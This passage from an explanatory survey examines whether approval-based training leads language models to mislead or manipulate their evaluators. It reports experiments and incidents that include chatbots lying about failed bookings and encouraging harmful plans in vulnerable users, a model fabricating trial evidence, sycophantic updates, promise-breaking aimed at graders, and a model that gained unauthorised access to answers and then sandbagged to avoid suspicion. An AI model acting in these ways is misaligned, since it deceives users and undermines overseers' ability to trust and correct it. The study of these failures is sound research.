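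Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The question-answering model received only the story's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly. In a rerun of the original experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

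Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning, and the full story for both models, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the task-specific setting. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

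Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long source, so the dispute is about how typical the setup was. The two sets of results are consistent, because training selects right answers only if the reward can depend on the facts, and otherwise selects arguments that sound right. People did accept more of the wrong answers after training, which is evidence that a reward model can pass on a weakness to readers who took no part in its training. But 58.5% is a poor estimate of what RLHF does when developers give the models the material they need.

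### Simulated users with different weaknesses

The evaluators in that experiment were strangers to the model, but a chatbot that learns from its own users may have a good deal of information about the person rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using only simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

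In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot tended to get a thumbs-down when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as using drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. It had been safety-trained and was almost entirely harmless in that setting at first, but it changed in only a few rounds.

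Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only 2% gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful plans in conversations with them and behaved properly with the rest. It did the same in a version where the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

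The reweighting formula explains why being rare does not protect vulnerable users. It applies separately to each prompt $x$, which here includes the description of the user, so the ratings of the 98% influence what the model says to them but don't enter the formula for the other 2%. A real network uses the same weights for everyone, so it first has to learn to tell the groups apart, as this one did.

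Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then more often talked users out of booking. This too is expected from reweighting, because removing the highest-rated answers lets the next highest become more common. Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly moved, and for the model that targeted 2% of users they did not change at all.

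These experiments show that training can find and exploit a weakness, but Williams and colleagues created that weakness by choosing which simulated users would reward harm. They call one of their settings unrealistic, and the experiments don't measure how many real users would give such ratings. They also point out that paid evaluators are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it and can use only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

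### Simulated readers and a reward for changing their beliefs

In all of these experiments, the reader's belief affected the training only through a rating. Other researchers have rewarded the change of belief or opinion directly. Cheng and You trained a small Llama model to move a simulated reader along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They describe keeping the reader's parameters fixed, so that the reader "acts as part of the environment dynamics", which matches the approval argument almost word for word. Over three rounds of conversation, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also did better against two simulated readers that were not used in training, by 0.33 points with one and 0.06 with the other. It had learned something about persuasion that was not specific to one reader, although the second figure is very small.

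*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model achieves such shifts, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor, with a numbered list of the evidence in each case. Another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror who could not see the list and reported the probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor's instructions included a request to be honest.

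The simulated juror's belief started at either 50% (neutral) or 10% (stubborn). Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised that belief by 86 points, to about 96%. The larger model's effect on the stubborn juror grew from 37 to 86 points.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that did not exist and a surveillance video from the pub. It also told the juror what to conclude, saying that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Fabrication also increased when Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which the models had not been trained on.

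A separate analysis of 8,800 games explains why these habits grew. Wei and colleagues measured how strongly the use of each of 42 persuasive strategies was associated with the juror's final belief, after allowing for differences between cases and setups. Misrepresenting evidence, dictating beliefs and giving false information had some of the strongest positive associations. By the covariance theorem, training should amplify these traits, and they grew the most. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, also had positive associations, and the reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest.

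This is the clearest experimental case of training that selects messages by the belief they produce. Chandra and colleagues had to write such a rule into their simulated chatbot by hand, whereas here the habits emerged from the reward. But the juror was unusually easy to deceive with fabrications. It was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it was following instructions when it accepted an invented note. A person would probably object to a surveillance video in a Victorian pub. The experiment also rewarded belief directly, so it doesn't show how closely ordinary ratings follow belief.

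### Whether the model recognised its own fabrications

A prosecutor model that invents evidence may be lying, or it may have lost track of what is on the evidence list. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from each prosecutor model before, during and after training. They showed these claims to versions of the same model from all three stages and asked whether each was true. In one form of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. The other form returned it to the point in the trial just before the claim.

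Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set. All versions made more mistakes when back in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is accidental, because the model fails to notice that a claim has no support. Selection can produce either deliberate or accidental fabrication, because the reward depended on what the juror believed, not on whether the prosecutor model could tell that a claim was false. A true-or-false question also cannot show whether a model aims its answers at its grader, which takes other kinds of experiment.

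Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this when tested, but they used about as many dishonest and coercive strategies as before, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause.

Instructions did not reliably prevent forbidden strategies either. A prompt that listed permitted and forbidden strategies reduced the forbidden ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training. Training on honest examples reduced them further, but they soon returned once training rewarded the juror's belief, sometimes after the model had written in its reasoning that they were forbidden.

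Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for every forbidden strategy that an automatic auditor found in a game, so a strategy increased the total reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the number of forbidden strategies per game fell by more than half in both models. Combining the penalty with honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced the number by 72% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one. Persuasion improved less with the penalty, however. The smaller model's belief shift grew by 27% with the penalty alone, compared with about three quarters after training on belief alone. Coercion fell more than distortion of the facts did.

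The penalty is also a rating from an evaluator that can make mistakes. The auditor was the same language model that played the juror, though it could see the evidence list. In a check of 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts. This suggests that the auditor is generally accurate, but longer training against it could favour the falsehoods it tends to miss.

### The GPT-4o update

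The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account, which Futurism quoted in *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

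A small change in the mix of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that the primary reward scores a flattering falsehood 1 point below the truth, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 1 point above. If only the primary reward counts, training at $\beta=5$ reduces the share of flattering falsehoods from 30% to 0.3%. If the ratings get 60% of the weight, the falsehood scores 0.2 points above the truth, and the same training raises the share from 30% to 54%. This can happen even if the ratings are a useful signal in general. OpenAI called them often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

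Users who give a thumbs-up are also rating answers to their own questions, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest.

The episode is good evidence that approval from real users can push a widely used model towards flattery, because the company that trained the model reached that conclusion against its own interest. It is weaker evidence about what users believed, because the update also changed the model's personality in other ways, and a thumbs-up may show only that an answer was pleasant to read. Some users presumably came to believe that their impulsive plans were sound, while others enjoyed the praise and ignored it, but the rating is the same in both cases.

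Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers thought the new version seemed slightly "off", but the company's other evaluations had not caught the problem. Users responded well to the new version in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, and OpenAI launched it. Choosing between two versions by how users react is best-of-N with whole models as the candidates, so the A/B tests, which might have caught the flattery, selected for it a second time.

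## Whether the trained system itself aims at its evaluator

The GPT-4o update could have made flattery more common even if nothing inside the model represented the people who gave the thumbs-up. The planning claim is that the trained model also represents its evaluator and chooses answers to steer that evaluator. A bad answer with a high rating cannot show whether this claim is true, because a model can produce one whether or not it considers ratings.

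Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is reward-hacking when it gets high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. It is reward-seeking when it reasons about what would get high reward and acts accordingly. In one experiment, a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of reward. A coding model might notice that it could hard-code the results its tests expect, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and write a proper program. That model is reward-seeking, but nobody could tell this from the program. A sycophantic model might have simply learned to agree, as the boat learned to spin, or it might agree because it predicts that agreement will earn a good rating.

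### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known case for the simpler explanation. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it preferred the reward with no pizza to the pizza with no reward. Turner strongly disagrees with the many people who expect reinforcement learning to turn very capable systems into reward optimisers.

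The training algorithm shows why. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods the essay covers, a single rated answer changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\; r(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely, and the rating $r$ determines how far to move in that direction. The rating is part of the update but not part of the policy's input. Its effect is to strengthen whatever computation in the network produced the answer.

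Suppose a user writes "I think it's P", and the network contains a routine that finds the user's opinion and repeats it. If the answer gets a high rating, training strengthens that routine. After thousands of such updates, the model agrees with people without working out the effect on them, much as a person says "fine, thanks" when asked how they are. It might keep agreeing even with a user who has just said that agreement will earn a failing grade.

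In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a model of the world and planning with it. The argument still covers ordinary RLHF, since PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, is one of these methods. Turner also defines a reward optimiser by its behaviour, so a system can be one without representing reward internally, whereas the planning claim holds only if the system has such a representation.

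### How a prediction of the evaluator could win

The update formula strengthens whatever computation led to a high rating. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can already predict a good deal about what people like to hear. If it uses such a prediction to choose an answer, and the answer rates well, the update will strengthen the use of the prediction just as it strengthens habits. Critics of Turner add that a model-free algorithm can train a network that has learned to plan internally. The main question is therefore whether predicting the evaluator leads to higher ratings than simpler habits do.

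The essay *Physics of RL* examines this with a toy model. Let $p$ be the share of attempts at a task in which the model reasons about its reward. Let $s_R$ be its average reward when it does so and $s_L$ its average reward when it relies on local habits. The core of the toy model resembles the replicator equation from biology, which describes competition between types:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(s_R-s_L).$$

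Reasoning about reward becomes more common while its skill, $s_R$, exceeds that of local habits, $s_L$. But both skills improve with practice and have the same maximum, so the advantage disappears once local habits catch up. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win if it starts with an advantage and local habits improve slowly, or if the two start equal and it improves much faster.

Training on many tasks favors reasoning about the grader over task-specific habits, because practice in such reasoning on one task can carry over to the rest. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model starts by reasoning about its grader in one attempt in a thousand. Before task-specific habits catch up, training on a task raises the log-odds of such reasoning by 1 on that task and by 0.2 on every other task. If developers train the model on one task, the share of attempts on that task with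 such reasoning reaches only 0.3%. With 20 tasks, the total rise for each task is $1+19\times0.2=4.8$, and the share reaches 11%. With 50 tasks, the rise is 10.8 and the share reaches 98%.

*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in simulations, where the rarer a habit is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be before it takes over. The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. Readers of the essay objected that such reasoning has disadvantages the model leaves out. One also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking.

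That last objection is important for question-answering systems because "agree with the user" is a simple habit that works on nearly every subject. Training on more varied questions therefore does little to make a model replace that habit with a prediction of the evaluator. Using more varied evaluators might, because if some reward agreement and others punish it, a model that can tell them apart will get more reward than one that always agrees.

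Two more recent frameworks try to measure these pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to quantify which pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the method is meant to give researchers shared measurements for testing them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under selection. The equation has the same form as the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues. In experiments with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits actually changed.

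Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" to mean the spread of traits that the reward does not target. Talk about graders could spread this way. If a model's most careful reasoning happens to mention graders, training will make such mentions more common even if they contribute nothing to the reward. A model that writes about its grader may therefore still be choosing its answers by habit.

### Using a grader and aiming at one

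Turner also distinguishes systems that use a grader from systems that aim at a grader's output. An AI whose goal is diamonds might compare plans by how many diamonds it expects from each. A "grader-optimiser" compares plans by what its diamond-grader would output, so a plan to trick the grader into reporting a billion diamonds scores very well. Similarly, a question-answering system that aims at its evaluator's output looks for the answer the evaluator will mark as true, rather than the answer that is true.

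One critic replied that both kinds of system choose plans by consulting a predictive model, and that aiming at the grader may do no harm. If the grader considers each plan carefully and gives low scores to those that would trick it, a grader-optimiser has no reason to propose them. The risk then depends on how often the grader fails to notice a trick. Turner answered that the two systems would think of different plans. Training that rewards high grader outputs teaches a system about the grader's weaknesses, so it will readily think of plans such as studying how the grader works. A system rewarded in training for producing diamonds would not have learned such tricks. The critic responded that the danger then lies in the history of training, so anyone who prefers the other kind of system has to explain how to train it. Turner admitted that he had no exact definition of a grader-optimiser.

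Approval training rewards answers for raising a rating, which is the kind of training history that worries Turner. It can therefore teach a model tricks that work on evaluators even if the model never aims at the evaluators. Every policy trained this way reflects its evaluators' tastes somewhere in its weights, but a system models an evaluator only if it has an internal state that predicts the evaluator's reaction and changes when the system learns something new about the evaluator. For the planning claim to hold, that state must also influence the answer.

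The system may care only about its next rating. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that would seek reward for a single action instead of a whole episode, and presents them as less likely to try to take over. When an episode consists of one answer, the two aims are the same.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about its grader influence its behaviour by changing those beliefs and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. If they do this by describing a grader in the prompt, capable models may recognise the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows a transcript in which a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. The model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

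Højmark and colleagues therefore used further training to change the beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts, that described what different authorities preferred. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on this set and another on a set with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

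The experiment needed two authorities because in early trials, models that learned about one authority assumed that others agreed with it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions. When the documents put two authorities in direct conflict, the model cannot please both.

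Let $R_1$ be the share of programs that use comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops, and let $R_2$ be the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A general fondness for comprehensions raises both shares and largely cancels out.

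To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right authority, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model had already leaned towards the grader.

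The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, in both directions. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely, and mixed in the other two.

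They then used the method on an honesty task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool but can complete its coding assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
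| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty therefore made little difference, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost eliminated the promise-breaking. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal, and it broke the promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report.

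Models' written reasoning about graders was a much poorer guide. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, both o3 versions mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts, although the late version was far more sensitive to its beliefs about them.

### Other readings of the o3 results

Højmark and colleagues found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning, which could have helped the later versions recall more of them, adequately explained the change. Better recall should also have widened the gaps between the other authorities, but those changed comparatively little.

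It is harder to rule out that the model was obeying the grader. The documents described what the grader wanted, and a model might treat that as an instruction, with no interest in the score. The transcripts suggest that the model was interested in the score, since they mention passing and failing, but the researchers picked them as striking examples. The measure cannot distinguish obedience from a desire for approval.

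The results also come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. Such training may not always produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues raise for any null result on a new model.

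Evidence from two other models supports the original finding. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their programs. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about editing test files, so the training seems to have taught these models something more general than that form of cheating.

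These experiments show that a model's beliefs about its evaluator can determine what the model does, which the planning claim requires, but they do not yet show that a model steers its evaluator's mind by choosing outputs for the beliefs they will produce there. The graders are automatic, and when a grader rewards list comprehensions, a program that uses them scores well without misleading the grader.

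Højmark and colleagues recount an incident from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that comes closer to showing such an aim. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It chose its output by what a checker would conclude from it. A single incident is little evidence of how often models do this, but this behaviour is hard to describe as a habit of agreeing.

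### Inside the network

A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for such beliefs in its models' internal activations. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not, and this distinction grew during training.

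Anthropic then pushed Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is the strongest evidence that a model uses such a representation, because suppressing one that had no influence on behaviour would not lower the reward. But the intervention can also disturb other computations, so the size of the drop in reward does not measure how much the model relied on its representation of the grader.

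A representation of a grader is also simpler than a representation of what a reader believes. To know that a program will fail its unit tests, a model needs to predict the test results. To mislead a person, it may need to track what is true, what the person thinks is true, and how an answer would change that belief. If Tiehen is right that language models cannot understand other minds, they could aim at test results but not at beliefs. Researchers could test whether a model represents a reader's beliefs by looking for an internal variable that follows the reader's belief when it differs from both the truth and what the reader has said. They would then alter the variable and see whether the model's answers changed while its knowledge of the subject stayed the same.

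### Behaviour that would separate steering from habit

Suppose approval training has taught a model to agree with users' mistakes. A developer then tells the model that a new evaluator, unlike any in its training, will give high ratings only to answers that contradict the user. A model that agreed out of habit would tend to keep agreeing until further training weakened the habit, whereas one that aimed for high ratings would start contradicting users in its next answer, even when they were right.

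Fast adaptation is not enough to show that a model aims at its evaluator, because the model may only be following a hint about style. The adaptation must also stop when someone else does the grading, and it must be one that training never rewarded. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that gave harmful encouragement only to the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. But training had rewarded treating those users differently, so the chatbot may have learned one habit for each kind of user.

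A more revealing test would vary what the evaluator can check and keep the evaluator's tastes the same. The answer would need two factual claims, and the evaluator could look up only the first in one version of the test and only the second in the other. A model with a habit of overclaiming would put falsehoods in both claims, while a model that steered its evaluator would put them in whichever claim the evaluator could not check. An honest teacher also adapts to a reader, by choosing simpler words or different examples, but the teacher's errors would not depend on what the reader could check.

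Researchers could also give the model a false belief about what persuades its evaluators. For example, documents could convince it that evaluators trust any answer containing a statistic, when they actually distrust such answers. A model that steers its evaluators would then add statistics and lose approval, while a model following habits formed by the real ratings would leave statistics out. The o3 experiment used documents describing what a grader prefers. Documents about what a grader fails to notice would test the planning claim more directly.

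## Whether rating each answer on its own avoids the problem

A strong objection to the approval argument starts from the point that a model aiming at its next rating may still ignore everything that happens afterwards. A chess program can be said to pursue an outcome because training credits it for a win forty moves after a sacrifice. In standard RLHF, each answer is a complete episode with a single rating, and later changes in the reader's mind can't raise that rating. According to the objection, such training rewards acts rather than outcomes, so it gives a system no reason to steer anyone.

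The difference comes down to one number. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. One-step (myopic) training sets $\gamma=0$, which leaves only $r_0$. If an answer makes a user more trusting and so raises next month's ratings, those ratings do nothing to reinforce it.

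Much of current training fits this description. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, says that RLHF relies on labels from single sessions and so reinforces replies that feel supportive in the moment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says that existing methods consider only immediate preferences, but *UserRL* (2025) is an exception. It trains models on whole conversations, and one of its schemes credits each reply with the discounted rewards of later turns. Still, the two 2026 papers raise a difficulty for the objection, which treats the short horizon as a protection. They treat it as a cause of harm because it does nothing to discourage flattery that hurts the user later.

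### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes the best-known design of this kind. A human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh rarely has to give one, and Arthur can imagine a Hugh with hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants.

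In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would consider good on reflection. If Hugh could not see the point of a brilliant move even after long thought, Arthur would not play it. Christiano accepts this limit. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he adds that Hugh needs to know only as much as Arthur does. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence.

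Christiano describes a version of Arthur that learns from examples. Hugh sometimes rates a past action, and Arthur learns to predict such ratings. Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". Arthur chooses each action by that action's own predicted rating, so it would try to influence Hugh's later ratings only if Hugh would rate the attempt itself highly. Christiano contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward and so has reason to take control of whoever supplies the reward.

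Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano admits that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. This admission is compatible with the claim because Arthur does not work to make Hugh's future judgement worse, but may exploit the mistakes Hugh already makes.

Christiano's remedy is to apply the same rule to Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur takes each step because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of a search for actions that fool him. Approval training of a language model offers no such guarantee, because it rates only the finished answer. Christiano warned about searching over possible agents as black boxes and keeping those that behave well. Such a search gives developers little control over how an agent works inside, and an agent that maximises reported approval in tests may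 not do so elsewhere.

He also argued that approval-direction fails gently. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh soon notices, unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed the mistake. Christiano described this as something Hugh would have to do deliberately, but the evaluator of the software installation did it unintentionally by giving a higher rating to a log that hid the error.

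### Judging the plan or judging the result

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with two other designs. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive, so it has an incentive to take over whatever produces it. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. A designer can solve it by having the system score its plans with its current reward function, which gives a low score to a plan for rewriting that function. But if the score depends on how much a person likes the plan, the system may gain by manipulating the person. This is the hard problem, and approval-directed agents avoid it by maximising a person's approval of individual actions.

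Suppose an assistant that manages a household budget has made an expensive mistake. It could admit the mistake, or it could spend a month persuading the owner that the purchase was the owner's idea. Persuasion scores well if the assistant rates plans by what the owner will say at the end of the month, because by then the owner will believe the story. It scores very badly if the assistant rates plans by what the owner would say today on hearing them described. The owner wants the same things in both cases, but the plan has changed the beliefs behind the later judgment.

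Demski names two drawbacks: systems that plan ahead have obvious advantages over one that doesn't, and someone has to trust the learned model that stands in for the human's evaluation. An example in the same essay shows why it is hard to trust anything learned from human labels. A developer gives a system labelled examples to teach it what building a bridge means. The system may instead learn the concept "whatever the humans labelled as building a bridge", which fits the labels at least as well. More examples cannot correct this, because an example that separated the two concepts would need both a positive and a negative label. A model that learns from evaluators which answers are true may likewise learn "labelled true" instead of "true". Demski suggests asking people about imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody is labelling anything, but is unsure how this would work.

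### When judging an answer means reading it

The owner of the household budget can reject the month of persuasion after hearing one sentence about it, before it has any effect. But an evaluator has to read an answer to judge it, and reading it is what changes the evaluator's beliefs.

Christiano discusses a version of this difficulty in *Abstract approval-direction*. He writes that an approval-directed system has an incentive to manipulate people only when someone shows them its actions, not when it carries the actions out. But he concedes that the system would optimise those actions so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. The distinction still offers protection with a robot, because a person can read its plan to move a crate without the crate moving, but a question-answering system carries out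 its action by showing someone the answer.

Suppose a patient asks whether a rash needs a doctor, and it does. Before reading either answer, the evaluator thinks "yes" is 60% likely. A plain, correct answer raises this to 70%. A false answer that cites an invented statistic raises the evaluator's belief in "no" from 40% to 80%. If the evaluator rates each answer by how likely it seems after reading it, the false answer wins, 80% to 70%. If the evaluator used their beliefs from before reading, the correct answer would win, 60% to 40%.

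Developers might therefore try to rate answers by the evaluator's earlier beliefs, but keeping those beliefs fixed also prevents the evaluator from learning from an answer. If the evaluator had begun at 40% for "yes" and "yes" was correct, it would score 0.4 and "no" would score 0.6, however good the evidence for "yes". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a similar problem with preferences. If a system scores everything by what a person wanted at the start, it may keep them wanting the same things even when they would have had good reasons to change.

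Another option is to describe the answer without showing it. An evaluator who hears that "the answer says no doctor is needed and cites a study that doesn't exist" will reject it. But someone has to check whether the study exists, and the evaluator has to believe the description, which is itself a text. If the question-answering system writes the description, the original problem returns. If an independent checker writes it, the protection comes from the checking. Hugh's long reflection also protects the evaluator through checking. Given hours, an evaluator could look for the study, whereas the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes per answer. More time helps because the evaluator can base the rating on more of the facts, regardless of how many steps the rating covers.

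A system needs little foresight to learn to exploit users' reactions, as training on real users' feedback shows. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn Love Reactions from its users. Messages that ended with phrases like "bye, sending love!" had often received these reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this signal and to 2.8% with an aggressive weight, and the aggressive version sometimes repeated the word over and over. This is evidence about pleasing people rather than persuading them, because a warm goodbye hardly changes what anyone believes.

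### One-step learners that changed their users

Rating each answer alone is supposed at least to prevent training from rewarding slower effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this in environments simple enough that any failure would be obvious. In one, a learner guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. A learner passes the test if it ignores this opportunity.

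The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. An agent that considers only the current round should therefore defect, and an agent that cooperates is giving up points now to get more later.

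Simple one-step learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only for the current round, but the comparison between learners rewarded longer-term effects. A habitual cooperator earns 0 per round and a habitual defector earns −0.5, so the training replaced defectors with copies of cooperators. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made failure more common.

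One-step Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If previous moves were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would correctly prefer to defect. But this learner tended to repeat its moves, so it mostly received the reward for cooperating after it had cooperated, and for defecting after it had defected. If each move came after the same move more than three quarters of the time, cooperating would look better than defecting.

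Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. It changed users more than an equally accurate ordinary recommender did, but only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the simulation guarantees some change in users, the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can increase that change. It doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way.

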